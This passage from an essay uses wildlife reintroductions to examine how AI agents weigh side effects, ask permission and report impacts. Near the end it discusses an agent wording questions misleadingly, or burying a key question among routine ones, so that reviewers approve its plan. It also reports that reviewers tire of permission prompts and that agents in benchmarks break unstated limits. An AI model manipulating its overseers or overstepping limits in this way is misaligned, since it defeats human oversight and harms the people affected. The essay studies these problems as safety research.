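The views also differ on whether wolves are the right way to reduce the number of elk. Wallach and colleagues quote some critics of compassionate conservation who argue that professionals almost always kill more humanely than wild animals do. If so, someone who counts only the suffering of elk might prefer marksmen to wolves. The willows would recover, but the park would have to keep sending marksmen, and the ecosystem would not regulate itself.

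## What have real restorations changed besides their targets?

The valley example assumes that wolves halve the elk and bring back the willows. In a real restoration, someone has to find out which changes the project caused, and how large they were, before sorting them into goals, means and side effects. This is hard even in Yellowstone National Park, where ecologists have counted the elk and measured the willows and aspens for decades but still disagree about how much difference the wolves made.

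### Twice as tall, or sixteen times as big?

A government hunting campaign cleared Yellowstone of wolves by the late 1920s. For most of the century, elk browsed young willows and aspens so heavily that few could grow tall. The US Fish and Wildlife Service began releasing wolves in 1995, while cougars and grizzly bears were returning on their own. Elk numbers in the north of the park fell, and many willows there began to grow taller.

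In *The strength of the Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction*, Ripple, Beschta and colleagues (2025) estimated that the willows' average crown volume, the space a shrub's stems and leaves take up, rose about 1,500% between 2001 and 2020, from 0.3 to 4.8 cubic metres. That made the cascade stronger than 82% of those in a worldwide collection of studies, and a later correction to the paper raised the figure to about 98%.

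Nobody had measured the volumes in these plots. The data came from Hobbs, Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Does restoring apex predators to food webs restore ecosystems?*, who had recorded heights, and the average height rose from 92 to 192 centimetres. Ripple's team turned each height into a volume with a formula that two other researchers, Kauffman and Cummings, had fitted to about 50 willows:

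volume in cubic metres = 0.31 × (height in metres)^3.25

By this formula, a shrub that doubles in height has about 9.5 times the volume. Applying the formula to the two average heights gives an elevenfold increase. The rest of the sixteenfold increase comes from averaging over individual shrubs, because one very tall willow raises the average volume far more than several short ones lower it.

In October 2025, MacNulty, Cooper and colleagues called the result circular in *Flawed analysis invalidates claim of a strong Yellowstone trophic cascade*. Kauffman and Cummings had calculated each shrub's volume from its height and two widths, then fitted volume to height, so height was on both sides of the equation. This is a fair criticism of the formula's impressive fit, but it goes a little too far. If width were unrelated to height, the exponent would be about 1. It is 3.25 because the taller shrubs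 the researchers measured were also wider. Still, the formula can't add information about plots where people recorded only height. Those plots are evidence only that willows roughly doubled in height.

The critics had other objections that seem harder to answer. Kauffman and Cummings had warned that their formula, which assumes a dome-shaped crown, would not suit moderately or heavily grazed willows. In these plots, animals browsed more than a quarter of the shoots in most years. The set of plots also changed, and only three of the 22 measured in 2020 had measurements from 2001. If the other 19 already had larger willows than those three in 2001, the increase is overstated. Hobbs and colleagues found no difference in height between their control plots and 21 randomly chosen sites, which makes a very large error less likely. Still, three plots are a weak basis for a claim about the whole northern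 range.

Both sides also published photographs. Those from Ripple's team show tall willows along Blacktail Deer Creek, where the willows used to be short. The critics' pictures show Yancey's Hole, which was full of willows in 1890 and still had very few in 2017.

Ripple defended the study in an interview with Spalding (2025), for *Yellowstone's Wolves And The Controversy Racking Ecologists Right Now*. The team says it asked a different question, about volume rather than height, and that field measurements support both the formula and the dome shape. It also says gaps in the data affect every other analysis of Yellowstone's cascade. Overall, Ripple said, the cascade is strong in many places and weaker where there are a lot of bison. The original paper says the estimate may even be too low, because wolves had already been in the park for several years by 2001.

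### The missing beavers

Hobbs and colleagues had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same willow heights. They also had better evidence of what limits the willows, from an experiment they began in 2001. They fenced some plots to keep out browsing animals and built imitation beaver dams in some fenced and some open plots to raise the water table. *Understanding controls on state-transition of riparian willow ecosystems on Yellowstone's northern range* (Cooper and Hobbs, 2017) reported how much the willows had grown after 17 years.

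| | No dam | Dam |
|---|---|---|
| Open to browsing | 60 cm | in between |
| Fenced | in between | more than 500 cm |

Hobbs and colleagues concluded that returning the predators had failed to restore the stream banks. Elk had eaten the willows that beavers needed, the beavers had gone, and without their dams the streams cut deeper into the ground and the banks dried out. Willows grew to the height expected of a restored stream bank only where they had both a dam and protection from browsing. Beavers can't easily return until there are tall willows, which are unlikely to grow without beaver dams.

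Ripple and colleagues accept that the lowered water table is holding back recovery in places. The dispute is about how much the wolves achieved anyway, and measurements from a single site can support either answer. Beside Blacktail Deer Creek in 2020, willows that elk could reach averaged 165 centimetres tall, while those protected by a fence averaged 195. Ripple's team took the small difference as a sign of a strong cascade, since it suggested that elk were doing little to hold back the unfenced willows. But the difference would also be small if both groups were short of water.

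Removing browsers has worked better in Rocky Mountain National Park in Colorado, where the collapse is more recent. *Rapid riparian ecosystem decline in Rocky Mountain National Park* (2025) reports that the area of tall willows there fell by more than 90% between 1999 and 2019 as elk and newly arrived moose browsed them. Inside fences, previously browsed willows grew by up to 500%. A forecast based on one park could therefore be badly wrong in the other, even though both have the same plants and main browser.

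### Who reduced the elk?

If wolves helped the willows, they did it by reducing browsing, so it matters how much of the fall in elk numbers they caused. Painter, Beschta and Ripple (2025) believe the cascade was strong, but in *Changing aspen stand structure following large carnivore restoration in Yellowstone* they attribute the herd's decline to several causes. Thousands of elk starved in the winter of 1996–97, and hunters shot many others that left the park in search of food. The newly released wolves probably had little to do with that first drop. As the wolves multiplied, they eventually killed more elk than hunters did. Bears also killed elk, and in one study they took more calves than wolves or cougars did.

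Bison also eat willows, their numbers have risen a great deal, and adults are too big for wolves to kill easily. *Bite‐DNA Shows Substantial Browsing on Willows (Salix spp.) by North American Bison* (2026) adds genetic evidence that they do a substantial share of the browsing. If bison increased partly because wolves left them fewer elk to compete with, their browsing should count against the wolves as another effect. If bison would have increased anyway, their browsing belongs in the baseline. An impact penalty would have to assume one or the other.

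### From 152-fold to 17.5-fold

The aspen figures needed a simpler correction. Painter and colleagues surveyed 87 stands in 2020–21 and compared them with surveys from 1997–98. They reported that 43% of the stands had new small trees, the first since the 1940s, and that saplings had become 152 times as dense.

Nobody found saplings in the plots in 1997–98, so calculating a ratio would have meant dividing by zero. Painter and colleagues therefore added half a sapling to each plot. Each plot covered 0.006 hectares, so the starting density should have been 83 saplings per hectare, but they used 9.6. MacNulty, Brice and colleagues (2025) pointed out the error in *Overstating trophic cascade strength following large carnivore restoration in Yellowstone*. With the correct starting density, the later figure of 1,460 per hectare is a 17.5-fold increase.

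Even the corrected ratio depends on adding half a sapling per plot. Adding a tenth of a sapling instead would give an 88-fold increase, and adding a whole one would give about a ninefold increase. It seems better to say that saplings went from none to 1,460 per hectare and leave out the ratio.

The recovery was also patchier than the average suggests. A fifth of the plots contributed 79% of the average density, and more than half the plots still had no saplings. The 43% included any stand with at least one small tree, and only a quarter of the stands had five or more young trees. Painter and colleagues had themselves described the recovery as highly variable, with few or no saplings in 38% of stands.

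By June 2026, when the critics' full paper was out, ScienceAlert was describing the effect as weaker than it and Painter's team had reported. MacNulty, Brice and colleagues say researchers largely agree that a cascade occurred, but disagree about how strong it was and how much wolves, other predators and human hunters each contributed.

### Subtracting an effect of unknown size

An impact penalty that exempts the intended effect needs a number for the size of that effect. In the valley, an unguarded release causes 2.0 units of change in total, and subtracting the intended 1.9 leaves 0.1 for the loss of sheep. Suppose an ecologist argues that hunters and wet summers would have brought elk down to 0.7 and willow up to 0.4 even without wolves. The release would then have caused only 1.5 units of change, 1.4 of them intended.

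If the ecologist is right but the designer still subtracts 1.9, the penalty is −0.4, so the agent receives a bonus even though it killed a tenth of the sheep. If the ecologist is wrong and the designer subtracts 1.4 on their advice, the agent is penalized for 0.6 units of side effects when only 0.1 occurred. The two estimates differ by 0.5, which is five times the harm the penalty is supposed to detect.

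This error wouldn't change the agent's choice about herders when planning the release, because the designer subtracts the same number either way and guarding still saves 0.1. It would cause trouble later, when people want to learn from the result. A designer who raises λ after observing harms, as Overman and Bayati do, would be reacting mostly to a mistake about elk and willows. Yellowstone's experience suggests that 25 more years of measurements might not settle the matter.

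If the designer exempts wolves, elk and willow entirely, there is no need for the subtraction, and the designer can count the sheep and ignore the dispute about willows. That is a good reason to prefer a list of permitted changes. But as with the poisoned elk, the penalty would miss any harm to an exempt species, such as a disease that the wolves passed to the elk.

Willow growth may not even have been the goal. The Wildlife Society quotes David Cooper, a senior author on the Hobbs study, as saying that wolves are native animals and should never have been removed. For someone who wants wolves for their own sake, the release succeeded years ago, and any growth in the willows is a welcome side effect.

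### What else changed around Yellowstone

Few people would list some of the best-documented changes as goals. Before the wolves came, about 80% of the northern elk herd wintered inside the park, but in the last decade about 80% wintered outside it. A deviation measure based on counts inside the park would show a much larger fall than one covering the whole herd, because elk that had only moved outside the park would count as losses. Wolves may not be the only cause of the move. Inside Climate News' *Reintroduced Carnivores' Impacts on Ecosystems Are Still Coming Into Focus* (2025) mentions irrigated fields outside the park as a possible influence on where the elk go.

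Hunters, like the one in the valley example, also lost a late-winter elk hunt near the town of Gardiner. Officials worried that wolves and people together were killing too many elk, so they had greatly reduced the hunt by 2005 and later ended it. If the fall in elk numbers ended the hunt, no way of releasing wolves could have avoided this loss, because the same fall was supposed to help the willows.

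On the other hand, fewer elk starved as predators became a more important limit on the herd and the herd shrank. In the 1980s and 1990s, winter starvation had been the main limit, and predators mostly killed elk that would have died anyway. Someone who counts every elk death as a harm would need to subtract the avoided starvation deaths from the deaths wolves caused, and herd size alone doesn't measure those avoided deaths.

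Wolves also affect smaller predators. Chris Wilmers and colleagues reviewed more than 170 papers on large carnivores in North America and found, in their own analysis of species counts, that large carnivores reduce smaller ones by about 18% on average. UC Santa Cruz's *What happens to ecosystems when you restore iconic top predators?* (2025), an account of the review, says that pronghorn and red foxes have benefited where coyotes declined. The 18% comes from correlations, so something else may explain part of it. Still, this side effect of releasing wolves seems easier to predict than the recovery of the plants.

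People's reactions can also be side effects. Wilmers told Inside Climate News that in some studies, deer and elk populations increased slightly where there were wolves and grizzlies. The likely reason is that wildlife managers overestimated how many animals the predators would kill and cut hunting quotas too far. An agent's forecast would therefore need to account for what the managers will expect.

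### Harm from the method

Restorations have done some harm that a better method could have avoided. Harm counts as avoidable if another method would have reached the same goal without it, as the herders' method does in the valley.

On Rat Island in Alaska, conservationists dropped poisoned bait to kill the introduced rats that were preying on the island's birds. The bait killed the rats, but it also killed bald eagles and gulls. The eagles' deaths did nothing for the birds the project was meant to help, so using a less dangerous bait or removing poisoned carcasses sooner would have improved the project without compromising its goal. The community of plants and animals on the shore recovered in later years. Anyone assessing the project in the first months would have counted the dead eagles and missed most of the benefit.

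The order of the work can matter as much as the method. On Macquarie Island, far south-east of Tasmania, managers removed feral cats to protect seabirds. Rabbits, which the cats had hunted, increased and stripped much of the vegetation, although ecologists dispute how much of this the cats' removal caused. A later campaign to poison the rabbits and rodents also killed birds. Dealing with the rabbits before the cats might have prevented much of the damage to the plants, but the bait would still have put birds at risk.

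*Rewilding and the risk of creating new, unwanted ecological interactions* (Delibes-Mateos, Barrio and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar risk on South Georgia, an island in the South Atlantic where Norwegian whalers introduced reindeer in the early 1900s. The reindeer helped exotic plants to spread, which is a good reason to remove them. But they also kept introduced rats from spreading by eating the tussock grass in which the rats sheltered, so removing only the reindeer would have risked helping the rats.

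Delibes-Mateos and colleagues also describe a failed release of rock lobsters at Marcus Island, off South Africa. Lobsters disappeared from the island in the early 1970s. They had preyed on whelks, a kind of sea snail, which multiplied without them. When researchers put 1,000 lobsters back, the whelks attacked and ate them, and within a week no live lobsters were left.

An impact penalty based on inaction would have been close to zero here. The island had no lobsters a week after the release and would have had none if nobody had acted, so little had changed except that some whelks had eaten well. The penalty compares only those two states of the island, which leaves out the 1,000 lobsters that died in between. Releasing a few dozen lobsters first would have been an easy precaution, and it would have given the same warning with far fewer deaths.

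### Harm from the cause of the benefit

Other side effects come from the same change that produces the benefit. Sea otters returning off western Canada help kelp by eating urchins, so people who harvest urchins lose part of their catch. No method of bringing back the otters could reduce urchins for the kelp without also reducing them for the fishery in the same place.

Otters also eat clams and crabs, which matters to other fisheries but isn't needed for the kelp to recover. In a causal graph, this loss is on a separate branch from the kelp, like the loss of sheep in the valley. A farmer can hire someone to guard a flock, but it is hard to imagine how anyone would guard every clam bed on a coast. So an effect can be separable in the graph but not in practice, though this may change for clams if somebody invents a good way to keep otters away from them.

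Reintroducing tule elk in California also had mixed results. The elk reduced a highly invasive exotic grass, but other non-native plants became more abundant and more varied. Presumably both changes came from grazing. A manager could weed out those plants, which would treat the side effect without preventing it, or could decide that reducing the grass was worth the side effect.

The Oostvaardersplassen, a Dutch nature reserve, is harder to classify. In the 1980s, managers introduced hardy cattle and horses to stand in for their extinct wild ancestors and keep the land from becoming closed woodland. The reserve had no effective predators and the managers did not control the herds, so only food limited the herds' growth. The animals reached high densities, and in hard winters large numbers starved.

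If the goal was open land with large grazing animals, managers could have avoided the starvation by removing surplus animals every year, as they do at Millingerwaard. But in a fenced reserve without predators, a herd left to regulate itself is limited by hunger, which leads to fewer births or earlier deaths. If a self-regulating herd was the goal, managers could have avoided the starvation only by choosing a different goal.

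The herds also ate so many tree seedlings that patches of woodland couldn't regenerate among the pasture. Delibes-Mateos and colleagues recommend a simpler solution to this problem, which is to leave refuges where young trees can grow out of reach of grazing animals. Fencing off a few patches keeps the open land and the herds, so this side effect can be separated from the intended change, like the eagle deaths on Rat Island, even though it came from the same animals as the starvation.

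| Side effect | What the project needed | Could a better method avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Eagle and gull deaths on Rat Island | dead rats | yes, at least in part |
| Loss of trees at the Oostvaardersplassen | grazing | yes, with refuges |
| Damage by rabbits on Macquarie Island | no cats | perhaps, by removing rabbits first |
| Smaller catches of clams off Canada | otters eating urchins | in principle, but hardly in practice |
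| Smaller catches of urchins off Canada | fewer urchins | no |
| End of the late-winter hunt near Yellowstone | fewer elk | probably not |
| Starvation at the Oostvaardersplassen | herds without management | only by changing the goal |

An impact penalty can help in the upper rows of the table, where the agent has another way to act and the penalty gives it a reason to look for it. In the bottom rows, the penalty can only make the agent do less of the project or none of it. Raising λ doesn't let otters restore kelp without harming the urchin fishery, so someone has to decide whether the kelp is worth that harm.

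### How often do the old interactions return?

Besides causing unwanted effects, restorations can fail to produce the expected ones. *Credit of ecological interactions* proposes a simple way to estimate what a reintroduction might restore, which is to count the species still present that are known to interact with the missing one. It warns that this count shows only the potential for restoration. Decades may have passed since the species disappeared, another species may have taken over its role, and animals raised in captivity may fail to form the expected relationships or may form new ones.

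Prey can lose their defensive habits too. In South Africa's Addo Elephant National Park, hoofed animals at risk from nocturnal predators are more active by day. Delibes-Mateos and colleagues infer that prey that have long lived without predators may lack such defences when the predators return, with dramatic results for the prey.

The evidence that large carnivores cause trophic cascades is weaker than Yellowstone's fame suggests. Wilmers and colleagues found clear evidence only in limited circumstances. On Isle Royale, an island of about 207 square miles in Lake Superior that moose could not simply leave, wolves reduced the moose population enough for trees to grow taller. On the mainland, Wilmers told Inside Climate News, predators limit prey numbers mainly where wolves and grizzlies occur together and people hunt little. Elsewhere, human decisions about hunting matter much more than wolves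 do.

The evidence is weaker for the idea that fear alone protects plants. Early studies in Yellowstone suggested that elk avoided dangerous stream banks, but later studies did not support the theories about which places elk would avoid. Wilmers and colleagues now expect cascades mainly where predators reduce the number of prey. In the terms of the previous section, the elk's fear therefore looks more like a side effect than a means, at least in Yellowstone.

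*Do Wolves Protect Forests?* (2025), a study of wolves and deer in Wisconsin, also calls the evidence for cascades from large carnivores relatively weak, and notes that critics have found methodological flaws in most of the published work. But Ripple and colleagues point to a synthesis of 24 studies of shrubs and trees along Yellowstone's streams, and 22 of them reported some increase in growth or in the number of young plants. These findings are compatible, because plants can respond in nearly every study even if the response is small, patchy, or partly due to something other than wolves.

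Introducing herbivores has had some clearer successes. Giant tortoises had gone extinct on Mauritius and its neighbouring islands, so conservationists introduced similar species from elsewhere to Round Island. These tortoises spread the seeds of native trees, helped young trees establish and suppressed invasive plants. Tortoises affect plants directly, while wolves affect them through elk, so introducing tortoises involves fewer steps that can fail. But Delibes-Mateos and colleagues note that some plant communities are too degraded for a replacement species to restore by itself.

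A single success rate for all these projects would not be much use, because the outcome depends heavily on conditions. In a small-scale experiment in northern Utah, insect-eating birds could help trees grow only when insect damage was the main thing limiting the trees. When the trees were short of water, the birds made little difference. Willows in Yellowstone seem to have a similar problem, except that they lack beavers rather than rain.

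This uncertainty also changes what the agent in the valley does. Until now it has been sure that the willows will recover. Suppose instead that they recover with probability p, and that a failed release still leaves wolves at 1.0 and elk at 0.5 but raises willow only from 0.2 to 0.3. A failed release then changes 1.6 units, compared with 1.9 for a successful one, and earns no reward. On average, a guarded release scores

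3p − 0.1 − λ(1.6 + 0.3p).

The agent still guards the flocks only when λ is above 1. With an even chance of success, it refuses to release the wolves at any λ above 0.8, so no value of λ makes it both release the wolves and guard the flocks. Such a value exists only if the agent puts the chance of recovery above about 63%. That forecast might be reasonable for a small island with one kind of browser, but it would be hard to defend for a mainland valley with hunters, bison and no beavers.

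## Can people decide case by case which effects are acceptable?

An agent could forecast the effects of its plan, report the large ones and let people decide which are acceptable, whereas a formula has to specify in advance how every effect will count. In the valley, the park service would approve the changes to wolves, elk and willow and refuse the loss of sheep. Lindner and colleagues mention two ways to use people's wishes directly instead of penalizing impact. An agent can ask people what it may change, or infer what they want from the way they have left the world.

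### Choosing the questions

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), an agent sorts the features of its world into free, locked and unknown. It may change the free ones, must leave the locked ones alone, and treats the unknown ones as locked until a person says otherwise. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest path would dirty a carpet, and other paths involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot doesn't know which of these its owner would mind.

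Asking about everything would be tedious, so the agent first works out its best plan for every possible set of answers. A feature is worth asking about only if at least one of those plans changes it. In the example, this rules out one box and one door that the robot would never have a reason to touch.

If the agent still can't ask about everything that remains, it compares sets of questions of the same size. Let C be the features that people would in fact allow it to change, and let u(Q, C) be the reward from the best permitted plan after it asks the questions in Q. The regret of Q is then

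max over Q′ and C of [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)].

The regret of asking Q is the most reward the agent could lose by asking Q instead of some other set Q′. The agent asks the set with the smallest regret.

Suppose the agent in the valley may change willow but doesn't know whether it may change wolves, elk or sheep. There is no impact penalty, and the park has ruled out poison. The agent has four plans:

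| Plan | Reward | Further changes it needs permission for |
|---|---|---|
| Fence the willows | 1.0 | none |
| Send marksmen | 2.0 | elk |
| Guarded release | 2.9 | wolves, elk |
| Unguarded release | 3.0 | wolves, elk, sheep |

If it can ask about only two features, the regrets are as follows:

| Features it asks about | Regret |
|---|---|
| Wolves and elk | 0 |
| Elk and sheep | 0.9 |
| Wolves and sheep | 1.9 |

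The value in the second row is 0.9 because the agent might send marksmen when people would also have allowed wolves. So the agent asks about wolves and elk. If both answers are yes, it releases the wolves and guards the flocks, because the sheep are still locked. This is what the designer wanted, and nobody had to choose a λ. A third question, about sheep, could gain the agent only 0.1 points. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses worst-case regret to decide when to stop asking, and by that rule the agent could reasonably stop here.

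Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 small simulated rooms with ten carpets each. It always found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and in less time. A poor choice of questions wouldn't have made the robot unsafe, because the robot never changes anything without permission.

The method requires the agent to have a complete and correct model of its world, which is hard to achieve for an ecosystem. In the basic version, people can only answer yes or no to changing a feature, so permission to change the elk population would cover killing every elk, as with the earlier list of permitted changes. Zhang and colleagues discuss finer permissions, such as letting the robot move a box a short distance, but these increase the number of plans it has to compute. Even without them, that number doubles with every relevant feature in the worst case, from about a thousand for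 ten features to about a million for twenty.

A robot can also walk around a carpet, but some effects in a food web come with every plan. If recovered willows bring back berries, beavers and songbirds, then all four plans, including the fence, change those populations. The agent would start with no permitted plan. A later paper by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers this case. The agent asks about as few effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. In the valley, if people refused to allow any change to beavers, that would rule out every way of restoring the willows.

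### Inferring wishes from the present state

Shah and colleagues try to infer people's preferences without asking them questions. Their algorithm considers many possible sets of preferences and simulates how a person with each set would have behaved in the past. It then chooses the set that makes the present state most likely. If someone has been walking around a vase for a long time and it is still intact, that person probably cares about it.

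An algorithm that infers what people want from the current state of the world can recognize a welcome side effect, which a penalty on all change cannot. In one test, a toy train needed a new battery from time to time. One battery was already gone and the train was still running, so the algorithm inferred that the owner wanted it to keep running. The robot then supplied the next battery, although its task reward was only for reaching a door. Robots given the same task under either of two impact penalties let the train stop, because the penalties counted using a battery as a side effect.

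The same reasoning fails in the valley. There are no wolves because people killed them, so the algorithm would infer that people don't want wolves. That was true of the people who killed them, but the park service now wants the wolves back. Seventy years without wolves would strengthen the inference, just as a vase is better evidence of what people want the longer it has stood unbroken. The algorithm may also infer that people prefer a valley with few willows, unless its model includes the trophic cascade and can explain the scarcity as a by-product of killing wolves.

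The algorithm could also miss things that people want. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the air but did nothing to put it there, so the algorithm wouldn't infer that they want it. They consider this a minor problem for household robots, but it is a much bigger one for conservation, since most of the orchids and songbirds that people would like to keep are there without human effort.

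Shah and colleagues expected the inferred preferences to favour the present state and the task to require some change. They combined the two in a weighted sum, with a weight that a designer has to tune much like λ. They also suggested that the robot could tell its owner about the conflict and ask for more information, which seems the better use of the method in the valley. The agent would report that people appear to have kept wolves out for seventy years, and ask whether the park service really wants to release some.

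### Using the penalty as an alarm

An impact measure could prompt questions in the same way. Suppose the agent loses no reward for changing the valley but must report any feature that its plan would change by more than 0.05. If it planned an unguarded release, it would report all four quantities. The park service could then approve three of the changes and tell the agent to guard the sheep. The measure wouldn't have to distinguish good changes from bad ones, and an overestimate would only lead to an unnecessary question. But if the threshold were 0.2, the agent would not report the effect on the sheep.

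The alarm works badly when the ecosystem is already damaged. With the inaction baseline, the agent would have to report saving the declining willows, but not letting them die out. A manager who reads only these reports would not learn about the risks of waiting.

The designer could therefore require a second report, describing what will happen if the agent does nothing. For degraded land, this report may well be more useful than the first.

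### Tired reviewers and interested agents

People also have to read the reports carefully, and the best recent evidence on whether they do comes from software. Claude Code, a programming agent, can ask its user's permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one.

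Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to support making the classifier the default, and the testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. Still, the fall over a session suggests that people get worse at answering these requests as they answer more of them.

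Claude Code users were much more critical of whole plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval. A restoration agent should therefore probably ask a few questions about its plan for the valley rather than ask about every fence post. A classifier would be harder to use there because Anthropic's is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and a wolf release could easily count as all three.

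The agent's reward also depends on people's answers. In the valley, permission to change wolves and elk raises it from 1.0 to 2.9. If the agent writes its own questions, it has an incentive to ask about "adjusting elk numbers" rather than "killing half the elk". Zhang and colleagues' method doesn't protect against this, because it assumes that people's answers don't depend on how the agent asks.

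Nayebi ranks telling the truth above completing the task, which would discourage false reports. But a truthful agent could still put its question about wolves after fifty routine ones. It would be safer for someone other than the agent to write the forecast and the questions and decide when to ask them.

### One island's environmental review

Conservation agencies have long reported expected effects and let people judge them. The project to remove mice from Midway Atoll, in the North Pacific, is an American example. Almost half of the world's nesting Laysan albatrosses use the atoll's Sand Island. House mice became established there more than 75 years ago, when American forces occupied the island.

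In the 2015–16 nesting season, people first recorded mice attacking the albatrosses. The mice killed 42 adult birds that season and 242 the next, while the number of abandoned nests rose from 70 to 994. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2019) proposed to kill every mouse on the island with the poison brodifacoum and keep the island permanently free of rodents.

The National Environmental Policy Act requires an agency to examine the consequences of such a plan before acting. 10,000 Birds' *For the Birds Midway Atoll Mouse Eradication and NEPA* explains that the Act doesn't require a particular decision. The agency describes its purpose, the likely effects and the alternatives, which normally include taking no action.

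The statement of purpose matters as much here as the wording of the goal did in the valley. Trapping mice around the nests would leave some alive, so it is not a real alternative if the purpose is to eradicate them. It is an option if the purpose is to protect albatrosses, and managers had already been doing it. The no-action alternative serves as the second report suggested above. On Midway it meant letting the mice keep attacking birds, and the first two seasons showed how fast the attacks could increase.

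The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2018) concluded that the project was likely to harm one protected species, the Laysan duck, and unlikely to harm 16 others. The Service planned measures to protect the duck and the other species. It also scheduled the project for the dry summer, when mice have little else to eat, according to ACAP's *Draft environmental assessment to rid Midway of its albatross attacking mice*.

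The public had 30 days to comment on the 198-page draft. Environment Hawaii's *Plan to Eradicate Mice on Midway* drew attention to the possible harm to the duck. The Service says it considered all the comments, and its announcement, *Midway Seabird Protection Project Final Environmental Assessment Available* (2019), included a "Finding of No Significant Impact".

Under a measure that counts every change, killing all the mice on an island would almost certainly be a significant impact. The Service could say it was not, presumably because nobody regarded the loss of introduced mice as harm to the environment. The Service could use the word "significant" to exempt the goal without a formula, but only because people had already made that value judgment.

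Because the duck was expected to be harmed, the Endangered Species Act also required a formal consultation. Such a consultation normally limits how many animals a project may harm, and the agency has to consult again if it exceeds the limit. The park service could set a similar limit for the valley, such as a loss of no more than 5% of the sheep. Unlike the earlier cap on total change, this limit would rule out an unguarded release without requiring an accurate forecast of elk numbers.

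The process doesn't remove the conflict of interest, however. The Service had to formally consult itself about the duck, and it also wrote the assessment of its own project. An agent that forecasts the effects of its own plan would be in much the same position.

American agencies now have more freedom in carrying out these reviews. In 2025 the federal government withdrew the shared regulations for them, although the Act remains in force. The Supreme Court also ruled that year that an agency reviewing a new railway did not have to study the oil wells and refineries the railway would serve. How far a review should follow a chain of effects is therefore both a legal and a scientific question.

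Following the chain of effects carefully takes a long time. For a similar plan to remove mice from the South Farallon Islands, off California, the Service published a draft statement in 2013 and the final one in March 2019. It put the cost of preparing the final statement at $1,185,000. The appendices include a trial of how quickly the bait breaks down, a study of the risk to western gulls and a trial of scaring gulls away.

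Point Blue's *Restoring the Farallon Islands* lists further research that the Service used, including a study predicting that removing the mice would help storm-petrels, because owls would then eat fewer of the birds. So reviewers can trace an effect through several species. But this review took more than five years for a few small islands, and a mainland valley has many more species.

### Effects nobody predicted

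People can approve or refuse only the effects that someone has forecast. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, argue that even an AI with perfect knowledge of human values could cause catastrophic side effects, because it can't observe a complex system completely or predict it far ahead. For example, the mice on Midway lived among the albatrosses for about seventy years before anyone recorded them attacking the birds, so a list of questions drawn up when the mice arrived would probably not have included one about attacks.

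An agent can learn from complaints after it has acted. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) gives the example of a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because its model doesn't include that effect. The paper suggests that the robot learn from its user's feedback, or that people change the surroundings so that it does less harm. Feedback works well when the damage can be undone, as with a rug that someone can clean, but it would come too late for an orchid species that had died out.

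Singer and colleagues recommend collecting data at every stage of a rewilding project, so that managers can notice unwanted changes early and update their models. They also suggest using models as a "virtual laboratory" for trying out interventions, though they say planners rarely involve modellers from the start.

A more cautious approach is to release the animals in stages and ask people again before each stage. Suppose the park service first releases a quarter of the wolves, and the effects are a quarter as large. Elk then fall by 0.125 and sheep by 0.025. If the flock normally varies by a tenth from year to year, nobody could detect that loss by counting sheep. Herders would have to examine carcasses to find out what killed the sheep. The fall in elk might also be too small to help the willows, so people could learn from the trial that wolves kill some sheep without learning whether the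 project works.

Some projects can't proceed in stages. On Midway, any surviving mice could breed and repopulate the island, so the plan was to give every mouse a lethal dose. Managers can still test parts of the method beforehand, as they did on the Farallons with the bait and the gulls.

Each stage also needs a rule for when to stop. The IUCN's 2013 guidelines on reintroductions recommend that every project have an exit strategy that includes signs of failure and a limit on how long to tolerate them. The park service might decide in advance to stop if wolves take more than 5% of the sheep in a year or if elk fall below 0.3. Such a rule is useful only while the wolves can still be removed. Rangers might recapture a few wolves with radio collars, but they would struggle to remove a population that had been breeding for ten years. A trial of reasonable length would also miss any effect that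 takes seventy years to appear.

### Do current AI agents respect unstated limits?

Some automated conservation devices already make narrow decisions of this kind. In Australia, the Felixer uses sensors to distinguish feral cats from native animals and sprays the cats' fur with a poisonous gel, which they swallow when grooming. People decided in advance which animals it should poison, so its errors are fairly easy to define. But it doesn't predict what will happen to rabbits once the cats are gone, which was the difficult question on Macquarie Island.

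An agent that manages a whole restoration would have to recognize unstated limits and know when to ask about them. Recent tests give some idea of how well language-model agents do this, though the tests involve software and office work rather than ecosystems.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured several essential facts in each programming or database task and gave the agents a tool for asking about them. Four leading models from early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the facts, but 5% to 39% when they had to ask for the missing ones.

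The best of the four models on these tasks asked about 61% of the missing facts when it could explore the database first, but only 11% when it couldn't. This suggests that an agent can't ask all its questions before a release, because many will arise only during the work. Trinh and colleagues also found that training improved a smaller model's questions and its success on the tasks, so the weakness may be temporary.

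In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on tasks with unstated requirements, and the agents could not ask questions. For example, someone who tells an agent to delete old documents to free up space still expects it to keep active projects and files without a backup. The best model met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. The researchers had kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed, so models would probably do better on everyday tasks.

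Newer models still make such mistakes. In *BARC-Bench*, Li, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 110 ordinary office requests that an agent could carry out in a harmful way. One was to schedule a meeting about an employee's poor performance without revealing the reason on a calendar the whole company could see. Each agent tried every task five times, and stopping to ask counted as safe.

| Model | Tasks with no violation in five attempts |
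|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% |

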